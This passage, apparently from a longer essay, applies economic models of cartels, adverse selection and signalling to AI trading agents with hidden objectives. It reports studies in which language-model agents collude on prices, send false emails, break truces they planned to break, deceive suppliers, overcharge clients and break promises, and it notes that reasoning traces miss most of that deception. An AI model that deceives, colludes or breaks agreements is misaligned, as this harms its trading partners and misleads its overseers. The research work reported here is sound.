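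Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their model well. They illustrate the model with a price war that breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is close to what Porter estimated for the railways. In the model, these price wars keep the cartel together, although observers usually take them as evidence that it is falling apart.

Innocent firms also suffer because retaliation cannot be aimed at the culprit. A firm that raises its output lowers the price for every seller, whereas a buyer can drop a seller she distrusts. A volume-seeking agent in such a market would set off repeated price wars, and honest firms would lose profits in each one. The model also assumes that every firm knows what the others stand to gain, which a hidden objective prevents. If the price kept falling below the trigger more often than weak demand could explain,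 the firms would have reason to suspect that one of them wanted something other than profit.

Yao and colleagues found some evidence that agents need to see who did what in order to cooperate. In games with more than two agents, they learned to cooperate when they could see each other's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically and did not learn to cooperate, although the total is all they need to work out their own profit.

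### Sellers that differ

Keppo and colleagues tested how well high prices hold up when sellers differ. They used agents based on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that set prices for up to 1,000 rounds, with ten runs per condition. They set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor of either 0.95 or 0 into its prompt. The agents followed these instructions fairly openly, but each seller's prompt gave only its own discount factor, so it had to learn about its rival's from the market.

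Two patient agents settled at an average price of $1.80, which is 22% above the competitive level. The price was only 10% above that level when one of them was replaced by an agent that cared only about the current round, and 7% above when both were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices. The formulas predict a lower price in both cases. However, a seller that gives the future no weight cannot be deterred, so the theory predicts competitive prices when only one agent is patient, and something other than a threat must account for the 10% markup.

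A difference in ability between the sellers had almost no effect on how high prices rose. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter model reached prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following, though they took more than twice as long to get there. The number of sellers mattered more. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%.

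Keppo and colleagues did not require their agents to use trigger strategies, and they measured prices rather than punishment. Their patient agents often wrote about avoiding price wars, but we can't tell from this whether any of them would have started one.

### Forcing one seller to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test directly for retaliation. They copy a running market, including every agent's history and all the random draws still to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price by 10% for one period, then compare its rival's behaviour in the two markets.

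For example, if both firms charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original. That counts as a response of 1. A rival that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut, so only a larger response is evidence of punishment. The test also measures whether the cut was profitable. It detects agents known to punish. A Qwen3-8B agent instructed to punish had a response of 1.72 to a cut chosen to maximise the cheat's immediate profit.

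Of nine language-model agents that had no such instructions, only GPT-5.2 punished the forced cut. It matched the cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a best-responding rival. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Many of the other agents seemed to anchor on the numbers they were shown. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the prices and costs by ten, the agents' prices usually moved relative to the competitive level, although the change of scale should have made no difference.

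The agents' written responses did not reliably predict their actions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and the open-weight models in up to 16% of theirs, but none of the open-weight models retaliated. In a separate trading game, Qwen3-8B agents that could send messages mostly proposed acting together. None made a threat or responded when another agent stopped cooperating.

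Price records can also mislead. When an agent's price followed its rival's previous price, earlier researchers took this as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to care only about the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish anyone.

### What agents learn from the rivals they train against

Tran and Yu also trained small models to set prices, using profit as the reward. Most of this work used Qwen3-0.6B, and what the model learned depended on its training partner.

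Against copies of itself, the model learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore its rival's price. Against a partner that always copied its last price (tit-for-tat), it learned to stay at the monopoly price because the partner matched every cut, but it did not learn to punish cuts itself. It did learn to match cuts against a third partner, which undercut the monopoly price in about half of all periods.

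The researchers then paired the agents with copies of themselves. Both the tit-for-tat-trained pair and the cheater-trained pair charged about twice their cost and earned roughly one and a half times the competitive profit. Their prices were too similar to tell them apart, but they responded differently to the forced cut. In the tit-for-tat-trained pair, the rival did nothing, and the cheat gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. In the cheater-trained pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the cheat lost 0.18. This enforcement was fragile, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

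A costly price war would have been a better response to the cheater than matching, because it would have stopped the cheating for ten periods and earned the model more overall. No language model learned this unaided. Each training run included about 40,000 replies to a cheat, but only 5 to 23 of them were price wars, too few for the model to learn that they worked. A simple trial-and-error algorithm that tries every price did learn this in 49 of 50 runs, but it had thirty times as much experience.

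When the researchers forced a price war into one reply in ten, Qwen3-0.6B learned to wage one in all four runs. But in three of those runs, copies of the trained model waged price wars only in situations like the ones where the researchers had forced them.

These are small models in a two-firm market, and larger models with longer training may do better. But an agent that has trained only with well-behaved partners has had no chance to learn how to respond to cheating. Until a partner cheats, its prices would look the same as those of an agent that retaliates, and a misaligned trader could find out which kind it faces by cutting its own price.

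### Misaligned emails in Vending-Bench Arena

In the pricing games, an agent can retaliate only through its price. It has more options in Vending-Bench Arena, where typically four agents compete at the same location. Each starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and is eliminated after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. The agents buy stock from suppliers, set their own prices, and can see each other's prices and stock. They can also send one another money, goods, and private emails.

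Li and colleagues analysed 20 of these year-long simulations, in which 13 models ran a total of 79 businesses. When counting misaligned emails, they excluded announcements of an agent's own price cuts and proposals to pool orders to meet a supplier's minimum.

Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6% were misaligned. False claims made up about 65% of the misaligned emails, and collusion about 21%. Every simulation had some misaligned emails, and about three quarters of the businesses sent at least one. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their judge. When they repeated the whole analysis with two other models, the misaligned share was 11.5% and 10.4%.

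They then looked at what had happened before each email. The table gives the factor by which each condition multiplied the odds that the email was misaligned.

| Condition | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the last five emails from this partner was misaligned | × 1.65 | 1.25 to 2.18 |
| Sender's stock was low | × 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Each further 30 days of the year | × 0.895 | 0.836 to 0.959 |
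| Sender's revenue was falling | × 0.85 | 0.28 to 2.45 |
| Both agents ran on the same company's models | × 1.12 | 0.74 to 1.68 |

An agent that would otherwise send a misaligned email 10% of the time does so about 15.5% of the time if it has recently received one. Low stock has nearly as large an effect, but that result is less certain because with the other two judges the factors were 1.36 and 1.31, neither clearly different from 1. An agent short of stock depends more on its rivals for supplies, so it may lie to get them, or it may just be too busy to check what it writes.

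The odds of a misaligned email fell by about three quarters over the twelve months, which would take a rate of 20% down to about 6%. Under deterrence theory, they should have risen, because a threat loses its force as the known end approaches. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have tested each other early on and then settled into a routine, or that they had less to gain from their rivals near the end. Bankruptcy may also have removed the worst offenders, but it cannot explain the whole decline, since individual agents also improved over time.

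Capability had no detectable effect on how often models sent misaligned emails. The rank correlation between a model's earnings when running a vending business alone and its rate of misaligned emails was −0.07. Stronger models were also no more likely to aim these emails at weaker ones. The comparison included only twelve models, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The emails are weaker evidence of the agents' objectives than the headline rate suggests. A judge model had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 of the flagged emails. It found explicit intent in 33, mostly proposals to collude, and none in the 131 emails with false claims. But it also found 69 emails that had passed as acceptable although the sender's reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation. Both counts would miss any intentions that don't appear in the summaries.

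Most of the false claims were about past payments and deliveries. The agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against their bank records, and in 73% of these cases they had looked at the records within the previous day. The false claims could be due to carelessness or deceit, but not to a general inability to follow through, because agents kept 57% of the promises to send money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those in neutral emails.

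### Retaliation or contagion

An agent that lies in response to a lie may be punishing the liar, but several other causes would produce the same factor of 1.65.

Some of the replies are probably agreement. If one agent proposes a price floor and the other answers with its own terms, both emails count as misaligned, even though the second agent is joining in. Other exchanges may be shared confusion, as when two agents argue about whether a payment arrived and both get the facts wrong. The behavior might also spread by contagion, which requires no intent to harm, if an agent picks up the habit from the emails it reads, much as it picks up a tone.

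Li and colleagues found that the same agent was more likely to send a misaligned email after receiving one than at other times, by a factor of 1.42, so the link is not only due to bad agents writing to each other. The factor was 1.58 when they counted only earlier emails that contained a verified falsehood or an explicit proposal to collude. An agent's own earlier misaligned emails predicted the next one about as strongly as its partner's did, which fits habit at least as well as revenge.

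On balance, the evidence favours contagion and joining in over retaliation. Threats are the most natural way to retaliate by email, but threats and manipulation together account for only about 14% of the misaligned emails. The judge model detected no intent behind the false claims, and nobody measured whether the replies left their senders worse off or hurt the original offenders. The study is also observational, so a dispute or shortage affecting both agents could have led each to send misaligned emails without one email causing the other.

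To separate these explanations, researchers could copy a running Arena game, as Tran and Yu copy a market, and insert a false email into only one copy. A retaliating agent should turn on the offender and treat the other agents as before. If the agent also began to mislead bystanders, that would suggest contagion.

### Broken truces in later rounds

A newer Arena round, in summer 2026, had clearer provocations. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to charge at least $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14 itself. Opus 5 lowered its price to match, possibly only to protect itself. It then proposed truces that, according to its written reasoning, it planned to break. Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

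The rivals' most visible response was to email the simulated management repeatedly, demanding that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Such complaints take almost no effort to send. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every one received the same automatic reply that management "may or may not" act on it, and that management never did.

The agents' instructions also made deterrence difficult. TechRepublic describes their mission as making more money than the other models, which resembles the objective of the agent that cares only about the gap in profits. A price war that hurts everyone equally does not punish such an agent. The agents that broke truces may therefore have been acting loyally towards their principal.

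Andon Labs ran another round in September 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that these models did not collude, so they had no price agreements to break, but all three deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and won three of the four games.

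## Refusing to trade and charging for the risk

A trader who wants only to protect herself, not to retaliate, can refuse to deal with strangers, or keep dealing with them and build the expected loss into her prices. Either way, she only needs to estimate how many of the traders she meets are misaligned. Because she doesn't identify which ones they are, honest traders are also refused or offered worse prices.

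### When to stop buying from strangers

Suppose an honest seller's goods are worth $7 to a buyer, a deceptive seller's goods are worth nothing, and both charge $4. The buyer gains $3 from an honest trade and loses $4 from a deceptive one. If m is the share of misaligned sellers among strangers, buying from a stranger pays as long as

3(1 − m) > 4m, or m < 3/7

which is about 43%. Above that share she does better to buy nothing, and every honest stranger loses a sale too.

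She should drop an individual seller much sooner than that if she can easily find another. In the earlier marketplace where 10% of sellers were misaligned, one bad delivery raised the buyer's estimate of the chance that a seller was misaligned to 53%. Misaligned sellers there shipped bad goods only half the time, so this seller's next delivery has about a 29% chance of being bad. At the prices above, she would still gain about $1 per deal by staying. But she would gain about $2.30 from a deal with a stranger, whose delivery has only a 9.5% chance of being bad. She should switch, even though almost half of the sellers she drops this way are honest.

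### How honest sellers leave

The buyer could offer strangers a lower price before refusing to trade with them altogether, but that changes who is willing to sell.

Suppose a market has 60 honest sellers and 40 misaligned ones. Half of the honest sellers pay $3.90 to supply the goods and the other half pay $3. The misaligned sellers ship junk that costs them nothing. The average purchase is worth $4.20, so buyers accept a price of $4. If ten more misaligned sellers arrive, the average falls to $3.82. Buyers won't pay more than that, so the 30 honest sellers with the higher costs leave. The average then falls to $2.63, which is less than the other 30 pay to supply the goods, so they leave too. Only junk is left, and buyers stop buying.

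This is adverse selection, in which an offer tends to attract the partners one least wants when their type is hidden. The classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where the hidden characteristic is the quality of used cars. In his example, scaled up to realistic prices, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much. If every car were for sale, the average one would be worth $15,000 to a buyer. But at that price owners keep the cars they value above $15,000, and the average car still for sale is worth only $11,250 to a buyer. At $11,250 more owners withdraw, and the average falls by another quarter. This continues until no car sells at any price, although buyers value every car more than its owner does.

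The lost trades would have been worth $5,000 per car on average. Nobody bought a car, so nobody was cheated, and a count of fraudulent deals would be zero. Akerlof argues that the cost of dishonesty must include the legitimate business it drives out as well as what cheated buyers lose.

Hidden objectives can worsen the mix in the same way as hidden facts, but not all of them do. For example, the furniture maker's deal-loving agent would also stay in the market when the price fell, but its desks are sound, so it wouldn't worsen the mix.

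Insurers face the same problem in reverse, since raising premiums drives away the healthiest customers. Akerlof used this to explain why Americans over 65 found it hard to buy medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31% of those over 65. A marketplace that raised its fees to cover losses from fraud could similarly lose honest sellers first, because fraudulent sellers have wider margins.

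Akerlof also points out that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. If buyers judged an agent by the model it runs on, an owner who paid to make its own agent more honest would mainly improve the reputation of other agents running on the same model.

### The dealer's spread

A share dealer makes a living by trading with strangers and so cannot refuse them all. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out what such a dealer charges for the risk.

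Suppose an asset is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability, and the dealer does not know which. Customers arrive one at a time, and all say they are trading for ordinary reasons, such as needing cash or having savings to invest. A fraction *a* of them know the value, so they buy only if it is $110 and sell only if it is $90. The others are equally likely to buy or sell, whatever the price.

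If the dealer sells at a price A, the expected loss to informed customers is on the left below and the expected gain from ordinary ones is on the right:

½a(110 − A) = ½(1 − a)(A − 100)

Competition between dealers keeps the two sides equal, which gives A = 100 + 10a. By the same reasoning, the dealer buys at 100 − 10a. When a fifth of customers know the value, the dealer buys at $98 and sells at $102. Of every 100 customers, the 20 informed ones gain $8 each and the 80 ordinary ones lose $2 each, so $160 passes from the ordinary customers to the informed ones and the dealer breaks even.

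The customers in the original model don't give a reason for trading. Giving one would make no difference, because it couldn't be verified and informed customers would give the same reasons. Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, call the extra gap between the bid and ask prices the adverse-selection component of the spread.

Other misaligned traders can make the gap smaller. If another 100 customers arrived who traded for enjoyment and knew nothing about the asset, the share of informed customers would fall to 10% and the quotes would narrow to $99 and $101.

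The charge also shrinks as trading reveals the secret. After one customer buys at $102, the dealer thinks the higher value is more likely and moves the quotes to $100 and about $103.85. As more customers trade, the two prices close in on the true value. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that doubling the informed share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the gap between the two prices at any stage, but cuts the number of trades needed to reveal the information to about a quarter. The charge to ordinary customers doesn't shrink this way if informed ones keep arriving with new secrets.

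All this assumes that ordinary customers will pay whatever the dealer asks. Suppose instead that they will accept only prices within $3 of $100. The dealer can then serve them if at most 30% of customers are informed. Above 30%, the break-even selling price exceeds $103 and ordinary customers stop buying. Only informed customers are left, and the dealer would lose money to them at any price below $110. Glosten and Milgrom describe this shutdown as identical to Akerlof's lemons problem. Whether traders charge for hidden motives or refuse to trade therefore depends partly on how badly the honest ones need to trade.

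A market that has shut down tends to stay shut, because the dealer learns from trades and there are none. Similarly, the buyer who has given up on strangers won't find out if they become more honest. Glosten and Milgrom suggest that everyone could be better off if dealers took losses on some trades and recovered them on others. A marketplace operator could likewise pay for test purchases from unknown sellers.

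### A seller's first bad rating on eBay

Human buyers need much less than proof to turn away from a seller. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's weekly sales growth typically fell from 5% to -8% after its first negative rating. If those rates lasted ten weeks, a seller that started with 100 sales a week would have 43 at the lower rate, compared with 163 at the earlier one.

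Later negative ratings hurt sales much less than the first, but they arrived 25% faster. Sellers may have taken less care once they had lost their clean record, in which case the buyers' reaction made the sellers worse. Or buyers may have complained more readily about a seller that others had already criticised.

Sellers with poor reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This pattern is consistent with the last-mile betrayal that Reid and colleagues warn of, but also with a failing business that has stopped answering its customers. Ratings record conduct, and a negative one can result from a lost parcel as easily as from a hidden objective.

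### Expert services with GPT-5.1 on both sides

Some buyers cannot judge what they bought even after using it. A motorist whose car runs again doesn't know whether it needed the expensive repair. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for them in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, with GPT-5.1 agents as both the experts and the consumers.

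Four experts competed for four consumers, each of whom was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. Only the experts could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert $2 and fixed small problems, while a thorough one cost $6 and fixed both kinds. A fix was worth $10 to the consumer, who could instead stay away and keep $1.60. Each expert posted a price for each treatment. Once a consumer had committed, the expert could give the cheap treatment for a big problem, give the thorough one for a small problem, or give the cheap one and charge for the thorough one.

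The researchers set the experts' objectives through prompts. Some experts were told to maximise their own payoff, some to care only about fairness, and some to maximise the combined payoff of expert and consumer. Others were given no objective. Consumers saw the prices but not these prompts. The experts made no claims about what they wanted, so the experiment tested hidden objectives but not falsely stated ones.

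In single-round markets without any rules, consumers stayed away from every kind of expert except those maximising the combined payoff. They were right to refuse the selfish experts and those with no objective, who always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge $7 or $8 for it on average. That treatment was worth only $5 to a consumer who didn't know the size of the problem. But consumers also refused the fair experts, who were mostly honest and charged about $4 for the cheap treatment and $8 for the expensive one. With honest treatment, visiting a fair expert would have been worth about $4, compared with $1.60 for staying away.

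When the rules made experts liable for fixing the problem, every consumer took part, whatever the experts' objective. Erlei's earlier *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) also found full participation under liability, although all experts except the fair ones still overcharged. Liability works like an enforced guarantee, and sellers in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* deceived less when they could lose a deposit for making a false claim.

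The researchers also tried a weaker rule that let consumers verify which treatment they had received, so that experts had to charge the matching price. In theory, consumers can then infer an expert's incentives from its prices. An expert that charges $5 and $9 earns $3 either way and has no reason to give the wrong treatment. An expert that charges $4 and $7 earns more from the cheap treatment, so a consumer should expect to get it and gain only $1 on average. In single-round markets, the selfish experts posted $5 and $9 on average and attracted no consumers, while the experts with no objective posted $4 and $7 and attracted all of them.

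Refusal largely disappeared when the same agents met for 16 rounds. Experts cut their prices over the first few rounds, and in the markets with selfish experts and no rules, almost all consumers took part from round 4 on. Consumers were in effect charging for the risk by holding out for low prices, but this did not stop the fraud. The table compares these 16-round markets with an earlier experiment on people. Each cell gives the share of consumers who traded, followed by the share of big problems that experts under-treated.

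| Experts | No rules | Treatment verifiable | Verifiable, and experts recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% / 73% | 88% / 53% | 93% / 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 67% / 100% | 89% / 97% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% / 2% | 94% / 0% | 100% / 2% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 100% / 6% | 100% / 3% | 94% / 13% |

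Verification and recognisable experts together halved under-treatment among humans but hardly changed it among the language models, whose behaviour depended almost entirely on the objective in the prompt. The experts maximising the combined payoff resembled the deal-loving seller. Without rules, they charged so little that each lost about $0.80 a round.

Consumers sometimes paid too much given the risk. When they could recognise selfish experts but could not verify treatments, they paid $4.11 on average for treatments that fixed about half of their problems. That left them about $0.89 per visit, less than they would have earned by staying away. Over the 16 rounds, the four consumers in a market earned $55 in total, compared with the $102 they could have earned by never visiting an expert.

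Other income comparisons in the study are harder to trust. A market cannot average more than $12 a round if half of all problems are big and experts under-treat every big one, yet Erlei and Meub report about $15 for one set of selfish experts. The mix of problems may have differed between conditions. Also, all four experts in a market had the same objective, so the study cannot show whether dishonest experts drive out honest ones.

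### Used-car buyers who bid less often

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) mixed honest and deceptive sellers in *Agent Bazaar*. Twelve language-model sellers offered used cars to twelve language-model buyers over 50 steps. They planted one deceptive trader that controlled three, six or nine of the seller identities and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw a limited sample of listings and could bid on one or pass.

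Buyers made about ten bids per step when there were three deceptive identities and about six when there were nine. The deceptive identities' share of sales revenue rose from under 5% to between 10% and 17%. Buyers passed more often, but the number of honest sellers had also fallen from nine to three, so the drop in bids doesn't show that buyers were turning honest sellers away.

Buyers could have used ratings to be more selective, but they did not do so systematically. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the deceptive identities' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 out of 1. When Karten and colleagues told buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash to compare each price and rating with the description, the deceptive share of revenue fell by roughly 30% with six deceptive identities. These buyers were choosing better rather than just refusing more trades, since the number of trades stayed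 about the same.

### A marketplace with planted saboteurs

Buyers in *Agent Bazaar* could not recognise a seller they had dealt with before. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) gave their agents a record of every partner. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. Agents bartered with a limited set of neighbours. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The researchers told every agent to care only about its own point total.

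The researchers added four saboteurs after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150, bringing the total to 16 of the 34 agents. In the main experiment, the saboteurs were fully scripted programs that cheated on every trade. The results therefore show only how other agents respond to a cheater, not whether a language model would choose to cheat.

The honest agents had records of how often each partner had cheated over the whole game, with details of the last five rounds. They could therefore tell a reliable partner from one that had recently turned bad, and both from a newcomer with no history. In the version with a mediator, honest agents' earnings dipped each time saboteurs arrived and recovered within 10 to 20 rounds, as the agents learned to avoid the newcomers or trade with them only through the mediator.

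Saboteurs were unusually easy to exclude here because every newcomer was one, so an agent could refuse all newcomers without turning away an honest one. Being cheated also did little harm, since an agent lost only 1 point when its partner cheated and gained 2 from an honest one-for-one swap. Trading with a randomly chosen agent would therefore have gained points on average until two thirds of the agents were saboteurs.

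The researchers compared eight sets of rules. The table gives the average points each honest agent earned over the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, and over the last 50, when there were 16.

| Rules | No saboteurs | 16 saboteurs |
|---|---|---|
| Free mediator that guarantees the swap if both sides use it | 359 | 407 |
| Agents can cut links with partners and request new ones | 339 | 336 |
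| Automatic regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 |
| Binding contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 |
| Complaints for a fee | 206 | 189 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 160 |

When agents could only send messages, honest agents earned 11% less at the end than at the start. Their earnings held steady when they could refuse to trade by cutting links, or when the regulator suspended cheats. The two sets of rules that relied on agents paying to punish a cheat did worst, because agents left others to pay.

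However, most of the differences between the rules existed before the first saboteur arrived. Results with contracts did not worsen under attack, but contracts were so cumbersome that agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with messages only. Ng and Shen ran each version once and had no 200-round run without saboteurs, so the rise from 359 to 407 with the mediator may only reflect agents getting better at trading.

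In a second experiment, where every run included the mediator, a language model wrote the saboteurs' messages and cast their votes on the mediator's rules, while a program still handled their production and cheating. The most damaging version of this attack made honest agents suspicious of each other. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 1,367 trades among themselves, compared with 1,912 when the saboteurs were simple programs. They could see from their records that a partner had always delivered, but they could not tell what it intended to do next. Their total earnings were 13.3% lower than with the simple saboteurs. However, an early version of the attack had raised earnings by 14%, and each version was run only once, so differences of this size could be chance.

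## Promises, guarantees and reputation as proof of good faith

Honest traders lose business when counterparties cannot tell them from misaligned ones, so they have a reason to prove their good faith. They can promise to behave well, back the promise with money or point to their record. A misaligned trader can do the same, so each is proof only if a misaligned trader would lose more by offering it than an honest one would.

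### What a free message can carry

Suppose the furniture maker's agent knows a desk's condition on a scale from 0 to 100, where every score is equally likely. The buyer doesn't know the score and wants to pay $1 per point. The agent wants her to pay $12 more. If she believed its reports, it would add 12 to every score. If she expected this and subtracted 12, it would add 24, and so on. She therefore cannot trust any exact number it reports.

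Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that rough statements can still be credible despite such a conflict. Here the agent can credibly say whether the desk scores above or below 26, and the buyer then pays the middle of the stated range, $63 or $13. For a desk that scores exactly 26, the agent would like $38. Both prices miss that by $25, so the agent gains nothing by naming the wrong range. In general, each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. A bias of $4 allows four ranges, and with a bias of $25 or more the agent's statements carry no information.

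In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the theory allows. They typically reported the true value plus their own bias, so they reported a desk that scored 50 as a 62. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing.

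The receiver in this study was a program fitted to messages paired with the true values, so it had in effect learned each sender's bias. A buyer facing a hidden objective hasn't learned the agent's bias, and if she takes the agent to be unbiased, she overpays by $12 on every desk until she compares its reports with what arrives. The models' openness may also be only a habit. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the newer reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

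In *Verification Required* (2026), a disclosure rule that banned false statements largely stopped senders from fabricating, but they began to leave out unfavourable facts. Receivers became more pessimistic as the information became less credible, which would hurt honest senders too.

### Promises that cost nothing to break

A promise about future conduct is also cheap talk if breaking it has no consequences. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games for three to five players, including the Diner's Dilemma. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its move in private. They instructed it to maximise its own payout, so the temptation to break a promise came from the games' incentives. On average the models broke 56.6% of their promises, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B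 to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

That average is best compared with the score of an agent that ignores its promises. The researchers assigned each possible promise equally often. Three of the games offer two moves and three offer six, so such an agent would break half of its promises in the two-move games and five sixths in the six-move games, or 66.7% overall. GPT-5-mini broke exactly 66.7% at every group size, so its promises had no detectable influence on what it did. Most of the other models came fairly close to that rate.

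Assuming the other players keep their word, most of the broken promises helped the agent that broke them. About half helped the agent without hurting the group, as when a second volunteer drops out of a job that needs only one. Just over a quarter helped the agent but hurt the group, about 15% helped neither, and 5% helped the group but hurt the agent. The models broke their promises in 73% of the cases where they could gain without hurting the group, but in only 38% of the cases where their gain would hurt it.

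GPT-5.1 then read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking. For most models, the reasoning showed little or no awareness of the promise in the majority of cases. An owner who searches an agent's reasoning for talk of deception would therefore miss most broken promises.

An agent may take a promise more seriously if it made the promise itself. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had agents write their own announcements over ten rounds. The agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of them, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in the game about joint effort but broke 62% in the one about volunteering. In the game about a common fund, groups of GPT-5.2 or Claude agents broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the end. They didn't necessarily become more generous, since an agent can also keep its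 word by announcing that it will contribute nothing.

Sellers can also make conflicting promises. In *BazaarBench*, agents running on each of the five models tried to commit the same item to more than one buyer.

### Acts that cost a misaligned trader more

In 1973 Spence explained how people can use actions to prove things about themselves that they can't prove by words alone. His example was workers who get an education to show employers that they are capable. This works if studying is easier for capable workers than for others, even if it teaches them nothing useful.

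Suppose buyers pay $8 for an item from a seller they trust and $5 for one from a seller they don't. An outside audit costs an honest seller $2 per sale. It costs a misaligned one $5, because it has to falsify its records first. The honest seller gains $1 by getting audited and the misaligned one would lose $2, so buyers can trust whoever has an audit. The general condition is

cost to an honest seller ≤ gain from being trusted ≤ cost to a misaligned seller

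*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) notes that, in a version with two types, a pooling outcome is also possible under this condition. If buyers attach no meaning to audits, no seller has a reason to pay for one. A buyer can avoid this outcome by screening, for example by offering $8 with an audit and $5 without one, and letting the seller choose.

Honest sellers may end up worse off when audits are available. If 5% of sellers are misaligned and nobody gets audited, buyers would pay every seller $7.85. With audits, an honest seller keeps only $6. In the example in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025), an able worker ends up with 1.5 after paying for the signal, even if very few other workers are less able. If all workers were able, each would get 2.

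Signals also stop working when everyone can produce them easily. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimated this effect in job applications. More capable workers used to put more effort into their applications, which helped employers identify them. The paper simulated the same market without that signal, as might happen once language models write the applications, and hiring became far less meritocratic. An AI trader can likewise write a polished proposal with almost no effort, whatever its objective.

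### A guarantee with money behind it

A guarantee can meet Spence's condition without the waste, because an honest seller gets its stake back. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests such a guarantee in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market. A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform fixes these prices, but sellers can describe their goods as they like. A seller that offers a guarantee on a high-quality item stakes $8. The buyer can pay $1 to challenge the description and receives the stake if it was false.

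| Sale | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly described | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly described | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no successful challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high with a guarantee, successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of the deceptive sales, deception stops paying when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

This is the threshold for a single sale. But low-quality goods are also cheaper to make, and each seller has only $18 a round for production. That pays for four high-quality items, which earn $16, or nine low-quality ones, which earn $54 if the seller passes them all off as high quality. If the budget limits how many items a seller can sell, buyers have to challenge more than 53% of deceptive sales before honesty earns more.

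### Who pays to check

Buyers in TruthMarketTwin learn the true quality for free after each purchase. A cheated buyer with a guarantee therefore gains $7 by challenging and should always do so. Many real buyers would have to pay to learn the quality, like the motorist who cannot tell whether the car needed an expensive repair.

Suppose the $1 fee pays for that check. A buyer gains from challenging only if she thinks the chance of deception is above one in eight, since

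8 × 1/8 = 1

If every seller were honest, no buyer would check, and deception would earn $6 again. As in the earlier inspection example, the market settles at a mix, with one in eight guaranteed sales deceptive and buyers challenging a quarter of their purchases. Buyers then gain an average of $3 per purchase instead of $4. A stake of $16 would halve the rates of deception and challenges.

If the platform kept the stake, no buyer would gain by challenging, and the guarantee would deter nobody. Agents in Ng and Shen's simulated society lost points for punishing a cheat, so they left punishment to others. Giving the stake to the challenger avoids this problem.

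### What GPT-4o sellers did with the guarantee

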